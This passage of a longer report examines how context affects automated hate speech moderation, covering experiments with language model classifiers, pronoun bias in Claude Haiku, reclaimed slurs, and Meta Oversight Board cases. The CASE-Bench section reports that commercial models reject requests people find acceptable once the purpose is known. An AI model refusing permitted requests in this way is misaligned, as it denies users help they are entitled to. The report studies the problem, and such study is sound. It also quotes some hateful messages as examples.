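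They tested these on 21,480 tweets from hate groups' accounts and on 10,995 memes. A third of the tweets expressed hate only implicitly, and half of the memes were misogynistic. The classifier received each meme's caption and a written description of its picture. The table gives macro F1, averaged over ten runs.

| Input | Tweets: hateful or not | Tweets: type of implicit hate | Memes: misogynous or not | Memes: type of misogyny |
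|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia summaries | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Gemini's background, appended | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Gemini's background, encoded separately | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Gemini's background, inserted as a word | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
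| Post rewritten by Gemini | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Gemini as the classifier | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Encoding the background separately worked best, adding three points on tweets and six on memes, though using the older database had already added two of the three points on tweets. On memes, Gemini scored slightly higher when it gave the verdict itself. The background included Gemini's reading of the meme's implied meaning, so the small classifier's verdicts may have mostly reflected that reading. This explanation doesn't fit the tweets, where Gemini alone scored lower than the classifier did without any background.

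The background also caused errors. In the test set of about 4,300 tweets, the classifier with background missed 158 hateful tweets that the classifier without it had caught, and raised 187 new false alarms. If accuracy rose by about three points, as F1 did, the background must also have corrected about 470 errors. Some of the 345 new errors might have appeared anyway, since two training runs of the same classifier rarely agree on every tweet.

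Many of the newly missed tweets were short and openly hostile, such as "Fight me, communists". Brook and Markov suggest that a long explanation made these tweets look more descriptive than hateful. One tweet wrongly flagged as hateful warned about what becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right movement, does to a person's life. The background linked groypers to hateful ideologies, which seems to have led the classifier to flag the warning itself. Brook and Markov partly blame a prompt that had Gemini relate the background to hate speech, which contradicts their description of the prompt as neutral.

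Implicit hate is also hard for newer models to detect when they are given no background information. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on several datasets. Its macro F1 was 0.91 on comments from Gab and Reddit but 0.48 on extremist groups' tweets, many of them implicitly hateful. Rebalancing the training data raised the score on the tweets to 0.57.

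### The same replies with and without the parent comment

Yue provides the largest comparison of recent models with people. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 1.25 million news comments, answering the same question as the original raters. Sonnet 5.5 and several open models labelled a 5% sample. Each model judged replies both with and without the parent comment.

Without the parent comment, Haiku called 22% of comments toxic, compared with 7.6% for the raters. In the 5% sample, it flagged 65% of the comments that the raters considered toxic and 19% of the others. Because the others were far more common, the raters did not consider nearly four in five of the flagged comments toxic.

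Many of these false alarms involved the word "you". Among comments the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". When Yue made similar substitutions in clearly harmless comments deep in a thread, Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

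Some of these flags are defensible. Haiku flagged a comment suggesting that the person addressed had eaten lead paint as a child, though no rater had called it toxic. An insult can also be ruder to someone's face than about someone absent. But even among comments in which no rater had recorded any kind of offence, Haiku's flag rate rose from 8% for those with no second-person words to 43% for those with four or more.

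The parent comment didn't help Haiku, although it should have helped by showing that "you" is often just the person being answered. Replies deeper in a thread contain more second-person words, so Yue measured how the share of replies judged toxic changed with each level of depth. Among people who saw the parent, the share fell by 0.13 percentage points per level. For Haiku, given the same replies and context, it rose by 1.92 points per level, or nearly ten points over five levels.

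Across all replies, the gap between Haiku's trend and the original raters' grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level when Haiku received the parent. Sonnet's gap hardly changed. The pronouns also explained less of Haiku's error in this trend when the parent was included. Rewriting them in both the reply and its parent removed only a quarter of the error, so something else about an exchange between two people must also have raised Haiku's flag rate.

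Better instructions did not solve the problem, even when Haiku judged comments alone. The false rise became steeper by 0.26 points per level when Haiku was told that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, and by 0.83 when it could reason at length before answering. Eight labelled examples slightly improved its agreement with the raters but also made the rise steeper.

The bias varies with the question and the setting. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 11 to 28 points more often than those without it when Yue asked about toxicity. When Yue asked about the specific problem each dataset's annotators had looked for, such as hate speech or personal attacks, the difference was only 3 to 8 points.

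### Does a toxic parent count against a harmless reply?

When researchers pasted a parent comment and a reply together for Perspective, a toxic parent could raise the score of a harmless reply. A language model might make the same mistake even if the prompt marks the parent as context. If so, including the parent in the prompt should make the model's labels for replies correlate more strongly with the toxicity of their parents. Yue measured this by dividing the share of replies to toxic parents that were labeled toxic by the same share for replies to non-toxic parents.

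| Who judged the reply | Without the parent | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.70 | 0.98 |

The ratio rose for people but fell for all three models. A labeller that flags more comments tends to produce a lower ratio, which could explain part of Haiku's low figures. This tendency is unlikely to explain the fall for Gemma and Qwen, because Yue set them to flag about as many comments as the raters had.

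Yue concludes that models judge a toxic reply to be less toxic when they see it beside a toxic parent comment. The detailed figures for Haiku suggest a slightly different effect. Seeing the parent barely changed how often Haiku flagged toxic replies to toxic comments (68% without the parent, 69% with it), but it flagged more of the toxic replies to civil ones (65% without, 73% with).

This is a reasonable use of context, since an unprovoked insult seems worse than a rebuke. The raters who first labelled these replies toxic had not seen the parents either, so some of the replies may have been rebukes that people would excuse. The figures are evidence against the idea that toxic parents routinely make models harsher. But the ratios combine harmless and toxic replies, so a toxic parent could still lead a model to flag some harmless replies.

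### Reclaimed slurs and the author's identity

Members of a group can use a slur that once demeaned them as a friendly name for each other, even though the same word can be an insult from an outsider. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether models allow for this. They selected tweets in which users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles used a slur without apparent malice, but which an automatic classifier had scored as highly toxic. They turned these tweets into 109 templates and inserted eight different slurs into each. One template celebrates friendships between generations of the group.

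Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the tweets harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group that the slur refers to, and 82.4% when they assumed the author did not. The guidelines account for part of this difference, because most kinds of harm, including using a slur as an insult or stereotyping a minority, counted only if the author was an outsider. The models received the same definition, so they had to apply a stated rule as well as understand how people use slurs.

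The researchers gave GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral the post alone, then added a sentence about the author's identity, and finally added four worked examples with explanations. They report precision and recall, from which one can estimate how many posts each model flagged:

share flagged = share harmful × recall / precision.

When LLaMA 2 was told that the author belonged to the group, this was 0.155 × 0.92 / 0.18, or 79%. The models' scores without identity information suggest that only about 12% of the in-group posts in the test counted as harmful, which would lower the estimate to 61%, so the table gives ranges.

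| Who judged the post | Flagged, author in the group | Flagged, author outside it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5% | 82.4% |
| LLaMA 2, told the identity | 61–79% | 83% |
| LLaMA 2, with examples too | 23–30% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5, with examples too | 35–45% | 50% |
| Mistral, with examples too | 11–14% | 50% |

Stating identity alone changed LLaMA 2's judgments much less than it changed people's. Adding worked examples made the change almost as large as for people, but LLaMA 2 often flagged the wrong posts. Its precision on outsiders' posts was 0.81, no better than flagging them at random. With the examples, GPT-3.5 flagged fewer posts, whoever wrote them, and its recall on outsiders' posts fell to 0.53, from 0.80 with identity alone.

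Dorn and colleagues emphasize that the models did worst on 464 posts whose wording showed that the author belonged to the group, with an F1 of at most 0.24. Those scores are low largely because so few of the posts were harmful that even a modest rate of false alarms would make precision low. Every reported recall is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, which implies that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. On that estimate, LLaMA 2 flagged about 47% of the posts when given no identity information and about 17% when given the identity and examples. The lower rate is still far too high, but it is a large improvement that the F1 scores do not show.

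The particular slur in a post also influenced the models more than it influenced people. The choice of slur, out of eight, explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores when the model saw only the post, but at most 5% of the variation in people's judgements. Its influence on the models fell as they received the identity of the post's author and then the examples, so context partly corrected their reliance on offensive words. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

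### Personality instructions can outweigh context

Researchers sometimes tell a model to answer as a certain kind of person, to try to reproduce the variety of human opinion. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, tested this with the sixteen Myers–Briggs personality types. They first asked 293 students and staff at a university which of 20 offensive texts were hate speech. People of type ESFP labeled the most texts as hate speech, 67.5% on average. People of type ENFP, which differs by one letter, labeled more than 60%.

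The researchers then assigned the same personalities to four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. When Qwen2.5-7B judged 20,620 hateful or offensive tweets, its ESFP and ENFP versions disagreed on 63%. The ESFP version's internal scores favoured "yes" for every tweet, so the disagreements must all be tweets to which the ENFP version said "no". The personality description seems to have changed the model's general tendency to say "yes" much more than its reading of particular tweets.

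The two human groups differed by less than eight points, although they judged other texts. People the test classifies as guided by feeling tended to report more hate, while in the models, analytical personalities raised confidence in a verdict of hate. Some changes of personality mattered less. For example, two of Qwen's analytical versions disagreed on only 8% of tweets.

These personalities describe only the judge, not the tweet or its author. One incidental sentence about the judge can change more verdicts than the thread does, so a comparison of verdicts with and without a thread has to keep the rest of the prompt identical.

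### Chatbot replies and the circumstances of a request

The words "I agree" are harmless in most conversations, but a chatbot that says them after a user calls for violence against a minority endorses the violence. The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset contains 5,784 conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, with each turn labeled safe or unsafe. Anuchitanukul and colleagues tested classifiers on it in 2021 and found that context helped them little.

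Yue ran Haiku on the same conversations. Haiku was no more likely to flag a safe turn if it contained a second-person word, although it flagged turns with three or more such words more often. Between 56% and 75% of the safe turns address the other party, depending on their position in the conversation, so "you" is common in them. Haiku may have accounted for this, but the result does not show whether it can distinguish a harmless "I agree" from a dangerous one.

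In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested how verdicts on a request change with who is asking and why, rather than with the preceding conversation. A question about picking locks, for example, might come from a student on a locksmith's course or from someone planning a burglary. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench*, the test pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations.

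The stated context had a highly significant effect on people's judgements (p < 0.0001). With so many judgements, even a modest effect could produce such a p-value, so it says little about the effect's size. The models' agreement with the majority of people is more informative:

| Model | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% |
| Qwen2 72B | 84% |
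| Mixtral 8x7B | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 70B) | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |

If people's verdict differed between the two contexts for every request, a model that ignored context would score exactly 50%. GPT-4o would then have judged both versions correctly for at least 56% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for at least 79%. Where most people gave both versions the same verdict, a model could judge both correctly without using the context, so these minimums may overstate how often the models used it.

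Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches between models' and people's judgments in the safe contexts, particularly for commercial models. These models can reject a request that people consider acceptable once they know its purpose. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, agreed with people more than any of the open models did. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

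### Too little or too much trust in stated context

Rejecting a safe request suggests that a model trusts the stated context too little, but models can also trust it too much. When Mistral was given the author's identity and worked examples, its recall on harmful posts by group members fell from 0.65 to 0.28. It avoided many false alarms but missed most of the posts that annotators considered harmful even from an insider. LLaMA 2's recall fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.78, while its precision doubled, so a model can accept a statement about identity without excusing everything the author writes.

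Generated background can mislead a classifier in a similar way. Brook and Markov describe a meme that shows Bill Cosby and jokes about the effects of a drink, an allusion to drugging and assaulting women. Gemini misidentified Cosby as a character from a family sitcom and explained the joke as a warning against overindulgence. The classifier labeled the meme misogynous without this background but harmless with it. The background caused 131 new errors among about 2,200 test memes, but if accuracy rose by six points, as F1 did, it also corrected about 260.

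A platform can check a parent comment against its own records, but it often cannot check a user's claim to belong to a group or to need dangerous information for work. Dorn et al. and Sun et al. both presented such details to the models as facts. A harder test would attribute the same detail to a reliable record in one trial and to the user in another, then check whether the model gives the user's unsupported claim less weight.

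## What deployed moderation systems see, and cases they got wrong

In an experiment, researchers decide what a model receives, but on a live platform its input depends on what the moderation software accepts and what the platform sends to that software.

### What moderation services accept

The client code that Google (2020) published for Perspective lets a request include the context of the comment to be scored, either as an article with a parent comment or as a list of messages such as a forum thread. Customers can also name their community, which Google wanted to know so that it could explore separate models for communities with different norms. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective gives a text the same score in every context, so filling in these fields apparently doesn't change the score.

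A customer can instead submit the parent comment and the reply as one text, as researchers did in their tests. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input, and Hartmann and colleagues found that the published documentation doesn't mention this limit. If the parent comment comes first and exceeds the limit, the score reflects only the parent.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Neither fact shows whether any publisher sent parent comments with its requests. Publishers that still use the service need a replacement by the end of 2026, and Perspective API offers no direct migration support.

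One possible replacement is OpenAI's free moderation service. A request consists of a model name and an input, which can be one text, several texts, or text and images. It has no separate field for a parent comment, so a developer who wants to include one has to join it to the reply. A flag on the joined text doesn't show which of the two comments caused it.

The service accepts pictures but checks them only for some kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm. OpenAI lists hate and harassment as text-only categories, so a friendly caption over an insulting picture would probably get a low hate score. OpenAI also warns that a chatbot's refusal can be flagged for discussing harmful content, an error much like mistaking counter speech for hate. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions.

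OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the model's area under the precision-recall curve as 0.79 for hate and 0.83 for harassment, based on public data available in September 2024. It gives no separate figure for replies that people judged in the context of a thread, so a platform can't tell from these results how the model handles them.

Classifiers that follow a written policy are more flexible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a policy and the content to classify, which can be a full chat. A platform can therefore supply a whole thread and instruct the model to judge only the last message. It can also add an exception for counter speech to the policy. The models handle only text. OpenAI says platforms run them on their own infrastructure.

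The models don't always apply a policy correctly. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently of the others, would score only 47%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than these models.

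Models of this kind are too slow and costly to run on everything a large platform publishes. For some of its own products, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what a similar internal model reviews. The larger model can catch only what the small classifier passes on. Suppose the small classifier reads just the target comment, and passes on 90% of openly hateful replies but 20% of those that are hateful only in context. Even a perfect second model that reads the whole thread would then miss 80% of the replies in the latter group.

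Much of what outsiders know about Meta's moderation systems comes from its answers to the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. According to the board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta's classifiers analyse the entire post and its key metadata, and its human reviewers should also consider the main post and related comments when they judge an emoji. Meta also uses large language models to give a second opinion, mainly on content already flagged for removal. This can prevent wrongful removals but does little to catch hate that the classifiers missed.

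### Where Meta's rules depend on context

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, as it stood in November 2026, prohibits slurs, dehumanizing comparisons and other direct attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Meta makes exceptions for people who:

- repeat hateful words in order to condemn or report them
- use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way
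- satirize hateful content, or attribute it to someone else in order to mock or criticize it

A list of forbidden words can't account for these exceptions. A reviewer may need to see the parent comment to tell that a reply condemns the slur it repeats, or to know something about the author to recognize self-reference. Meta allows condemnation, reporting and self-reference only where the speaker's intention is clear, and may remove the content otherwise. A reviewer without the context therefore has a reason to remove a post that the policy permits.

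In January 2025, Meta changed its hate speech policy and its enforcement. It renamed the policy "hateful conduct" and removed several prohibitions, including those on expressing hatred of a protected group, calling transgender people "it" and describing women as property. Meta now explicitly allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate.

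The revised policy also allows some insulting language in discussions of political or religious topics such as immigration. Whether an insult is part of such a discussion can depend on the rest of the thread. An earlier version of this passage, which covered romantic break-ups and support groups, required people to make their intent clear. Meta dropped that requirement here but kept it for slurs.

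Before January 7, 2025, Meta's software detected and removed violations without waiting for reports. Meta told the Board that removals for hateful conduct now depend on reports from users and escalations from organizations it calls Trusted Partners, although it may still act proactively in countries in crisis. People who report a comment have usually seen it in its thread, which should help Meta find hate that is apparent only in context, provided the reviewer sees the thread too.

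### Chess players and the word "black"

Sometimes the missing context is the topic of a forum. In June 2020, YouTube blocked a popular chess channel while its owner, Antonio Radić, was presenting a podcast, and restored it within 24 hours. YouTube gave no specific reason, but Radić guessed that software had misunderstood talk of black against white.

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2021), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested whether hate speech classifiers wrongly flag chess discussion. They ran two classifiers, one trained on tweets and the other on posts from a white supremacist forum, on 681,995 comments from five YouTube chess channels. They then read about 1,000 of the comments that at least one classifier had flagged and found no obvious hate in 82% of them.

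That figure is the share of false alarms among flagged comments, not the share of chess comments that the classifiers flagged. The study didn't test YouTube's system, so it can't confirm Radić's guess. But it shows how a classifier can fail when it doesn't account for the fact that the comments are about a board game. OpenAI has tried to reduce a related error by training its moderation model on artificial sentences that make the same insulting claim about an ethnic group in one case and a "black blanket" in another.

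### Reviewers who had the context and still removed the post

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted on Facebook a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells. Its title was "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a phrase from the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Indigenous children in the United States. The artist explained that the belt was about unmarked graves at a former residential school in Kamloops, Canada, and that its "sole purpose" was to raise awareness.

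According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision, one classifier gave the post a low probability of being hate speech. A second used contextual signals to estimate how many people might see the post, not to interpret its words. It predicted a large audience, so Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer. The reviewer removed the post, and another upheld the removal when the artist appealed. Meta restored the post only after the Board selected the case.

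Meta told the Board that a reviewer didn't have to know the history of the phrase, because the artist had explained the purpose of the work in the post. Both reviewers were in the Asia-Pacific region, and the Board suggested that they may have been less familiar with the oppression of Indigenous peoples in North America.

A lack of local knowledge is a less likely explanation for a case from November 2021, in which all the reviewers were fluent Arabic speakers. An Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of words that people use to demean effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, explained that the author did not condone such use and wanted to reclaim the words. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) describes five reviews:

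1. Someone reported the post for nudity or sexual activity, and a moderator left it up.
2. Another user reported it for sexual solicitation, and a second moderator removed it as hate speech.
3. The author appealed, and a third moderator restored it.
4. Another user reported it as hate speech, and a fourth moderator removed it.
5. The author appealed again, and a fifth moderator upheld the removal.

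Meta restored the post after an employee happened to notice the removal and asked an internal team to review it. The Board found that the caption and other context clearly placed the post within the exceptions for condemnation and empowering use.

Meta attributed the removals to reviews of the pictures containing particular slurs, so moderators may have given the caption too little weight. But Meta could not establish the cause in either case because its moderators did not record their reasons. The two cases suggest that giving reviewers the context does not ensure they use it.

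### One image out of eight

In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel, a single post of eight images that readers swipe through. The poem criticized the government and people's indifference to how it affected vulnerable groups, and called on readers to protest. The second image contained slurs for gay men and transgender women.

Meta's software flagged that image and sent it to a moderator, who could not see the other seven. The moderator removed the image, and Meta recorded a strike against the author. The author appealed, but a second reviewer upheld the decision. After the Board selected the case, Meta's policy experts read the whole poem, restored the image and withdrew the strike.

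In *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, the Oversight Board called it "virtually impossible" for a reviewer to recognize from one image that the slurs were used in a permitted way. It also criticized internal guidance that kept reviewers from using context to determine a writer's intent. Meta replied that it doesn't ask reviewers to guess at intent but lets them consider it when the content itself makes it clear. This standard is hard to apply when the reviewer can see only an eighth of the content.

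Later that year, Meta made nearly the opposite mistake with another carousel. A Brazilian user posted nine images about older lesbian couples whose relationships other people had dismissed as close friendships. Two images contained a slur that the user was reclaiming. According to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur, and later acknowledged that the slur appeared only elsewhere in the carousel. Meta seems to have removed a harmless image because of material in the rest of the post. A reviewer who read the whole carousel should have seen that it was celebrating these women.

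### A hateful comment that stayed up

In May 2025, an Instagram user in Ireland posted a video after seeing teenagers shout a racist slur at a Black woman in the street. The caption urged people to reject racism. Someone commented that they did not support the message, wanted the situation to "blow up", and looked forward to "glorious fun" with all the monkeys out in the street, using emojis in place of the word "monkeys".

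Meta's classifier couldn't confidently determine that the comment was in English, so it took no action. Sixty-two people reported the comment, but Meta's system did not prioritize it for human review. When users who had reported it appealed, a human reviewer left it up. Meta removed it in July, after the Board selected the case.

Beneath a video about a Black woman's harassment, the comment compares Black people to animals and expresses eagerness for more harassment. Without the video, the emojis of monkeys in the street could refer to a rowdy crowd. Meta gave the same explanation when it reversed its decision. The Board also examined popular public posts with the monkey emoji and found that it usually accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or light-hearted pranks, so banning the emoji would mostly affect harmless posts.

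The error probably had other causes besides missing context. Meta attributed it and a similar error in Brazil to ambiguous context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance on emojis, and problems with language and software. Its language models played no part in either case. Under the arrangement Meta described, they probably would not have helped with the Irish comment, because nothing had flagged it for removal.

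### Why cases and appeals give no error rate

These cases show how errors happen but not how often. Users appeal cases to the Board or Meta refers them, and the Board chooses those that raise wider issues. A mistake that nobody notices, or that Meta corrects on the first appeal, is unlikely to reach the Board.

Appeals statistics cover far more decisions but have similar gaps. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts appeals and restored content. Meta restores content when it finds that it removed it by mistake, sometimes without an appeal, and also when circumstances change. Many users never appeal, and reviewers upheld wrongful removals in the cases of the wampum belt, the Arabic words and the poem.

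Suppose a platform removes 1,000 comments, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 40 of the wrongful removals and 90 of the correct ones. Reviewers restore 20 of the 40 wrongly removed comments and none of the other 90. The platform has restored 2% of the comments it removed, and about 15% of appeals have succeeded, but 10% of the removals were wrong. None of these figures measures how many hateful comments stayed up.

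To estimate its error rates, a platform would need experts to judge random samples of both removed and remaining comments, with the thread in view. Meta told the Oversight Board in the wampum belt case that it regularly compares decisions with those of expert reviewers. But it did not measure accuracy separately for permitted uses such as condemnation, because moderators recorded only whether content violated the rules, not which exception applied.

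An overall error rate can be low even when reviewers often misjudge the posts these exceptions cover. If the exceptions apply to 1% of posts and reviewers misjudge half of those, but only 5% of all other posts, the overall error rate is 5.45%. In September 2024, the Board recommended that Meta publish its accuracy assessments. Meta agreed to share global data confidentially with the Board, then postponed the assessment until its enforcement changes were complete. The Board had still not received the data when it decided the case about the lesbian couples.

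### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires all but the smallest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year. It does not require a separate figure for comments that depend on context.

Article 17 of the act also requires a platform that removes a post as illegal or contrary to its rules to give the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automated tools and how to contest the decision. If the platform removed the post under its own rules, the statement must also explain why the post breaks them.

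Under Article 20, users can complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. People who reported content as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Small companies are generally exempt from these rules. Users can take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

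These duties would make it harder for a company to say, as Meta did in the 2021 cases, that it doesn't know why its reviewers removed a post. But neither article expressly requires the reviewer to see the thread. Two people reviewed the Argentine poem, and both based their decisions on one image. Human review is a weak safeguard for a post that depends on context unless the reviewer can see that context.

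### Context for every comment or only on appeal

If a team reviews 100,000 comments a day, spending five extra seconds on each to read its parent comment adds about 139 hours of work a day. The Board acknowledged that showing reviewers whole carousels could slow them down, but still recommended it. Software can read parent comments much faster, though a reasoning model adds delay and cost. In some of OpenAI's product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

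A platform could save most of this effort by looking at context only when someone appeals. But a wrongful removal then stands until the appeal succeeds, which can be too late. The Argentine poem, for example, called for protest shortly before a large march. Waiting for appeals also leaves many errors undiscovered, since some authors never appeal and a bland reply that endorses violence may go unreported.

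A more practical arrangement would have reviewers read the parent comment, and the rest of the post or thread if necessary, before they removed anything. This would limit the extra reading to comments that people or software had already flagged. To find hidden hate, software would read every reply with its parent and send suspicious pairs to reviewers. Classifiers should not remove these replies on their own, because they have gained little from parent comments in most experiments. The models that predict context sensitivity could help reviewers set priorities, but mainly for comments that look worse alone than in their threads.

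### Deleted comments, privacy and false claims

Context can disappear before a reviewer looks for it. If a platform removes a hateful comment but leaves an angry reply that condemned it, the reply can look like unprovoked abuse. The platform could save a copy of the thread when someone reports a comment or a reviewer removes one. To let the reviewer of a later complaint see the same conversation, it would need to keep the copy for at least six months for European users. The copy may then include comments that their authors chose to delete.

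A thread also contains the words of people who have nothing to do with the complaint. By default, Google's client code lets Perspective store the comment and its context for debugging, but customers can opt out. Platforms can avoid sending threads to another company by running an open model on their own computers. The exception for self-reference raises a harder problem, because a platform may need to know an author's ethnicity or sexual orientation to apply it. European data protection law restricts the use of such information, and users may have good reason to keep it private.

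Users have been able to add an explanation to their appeals since August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram, according to *adding context to user appeals*, an unofficial copy of a Meta page. This could help someone like the wampum belt artist, but anyone who posts a slur can also claim to be raising awareness. Claims about an author's identity are especially hard to check. In its 2021 guidance, Meta told moderators that a clear statement of intent does not always change the meaning of hateful content.

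People who report content can mislead moderators too. The user who wrote the post about Arabic words told the Board that homophobic trolls had mass-reported the account's posts. Since January 2025, Meta's removals for hateful conduct have depended more on user reports.
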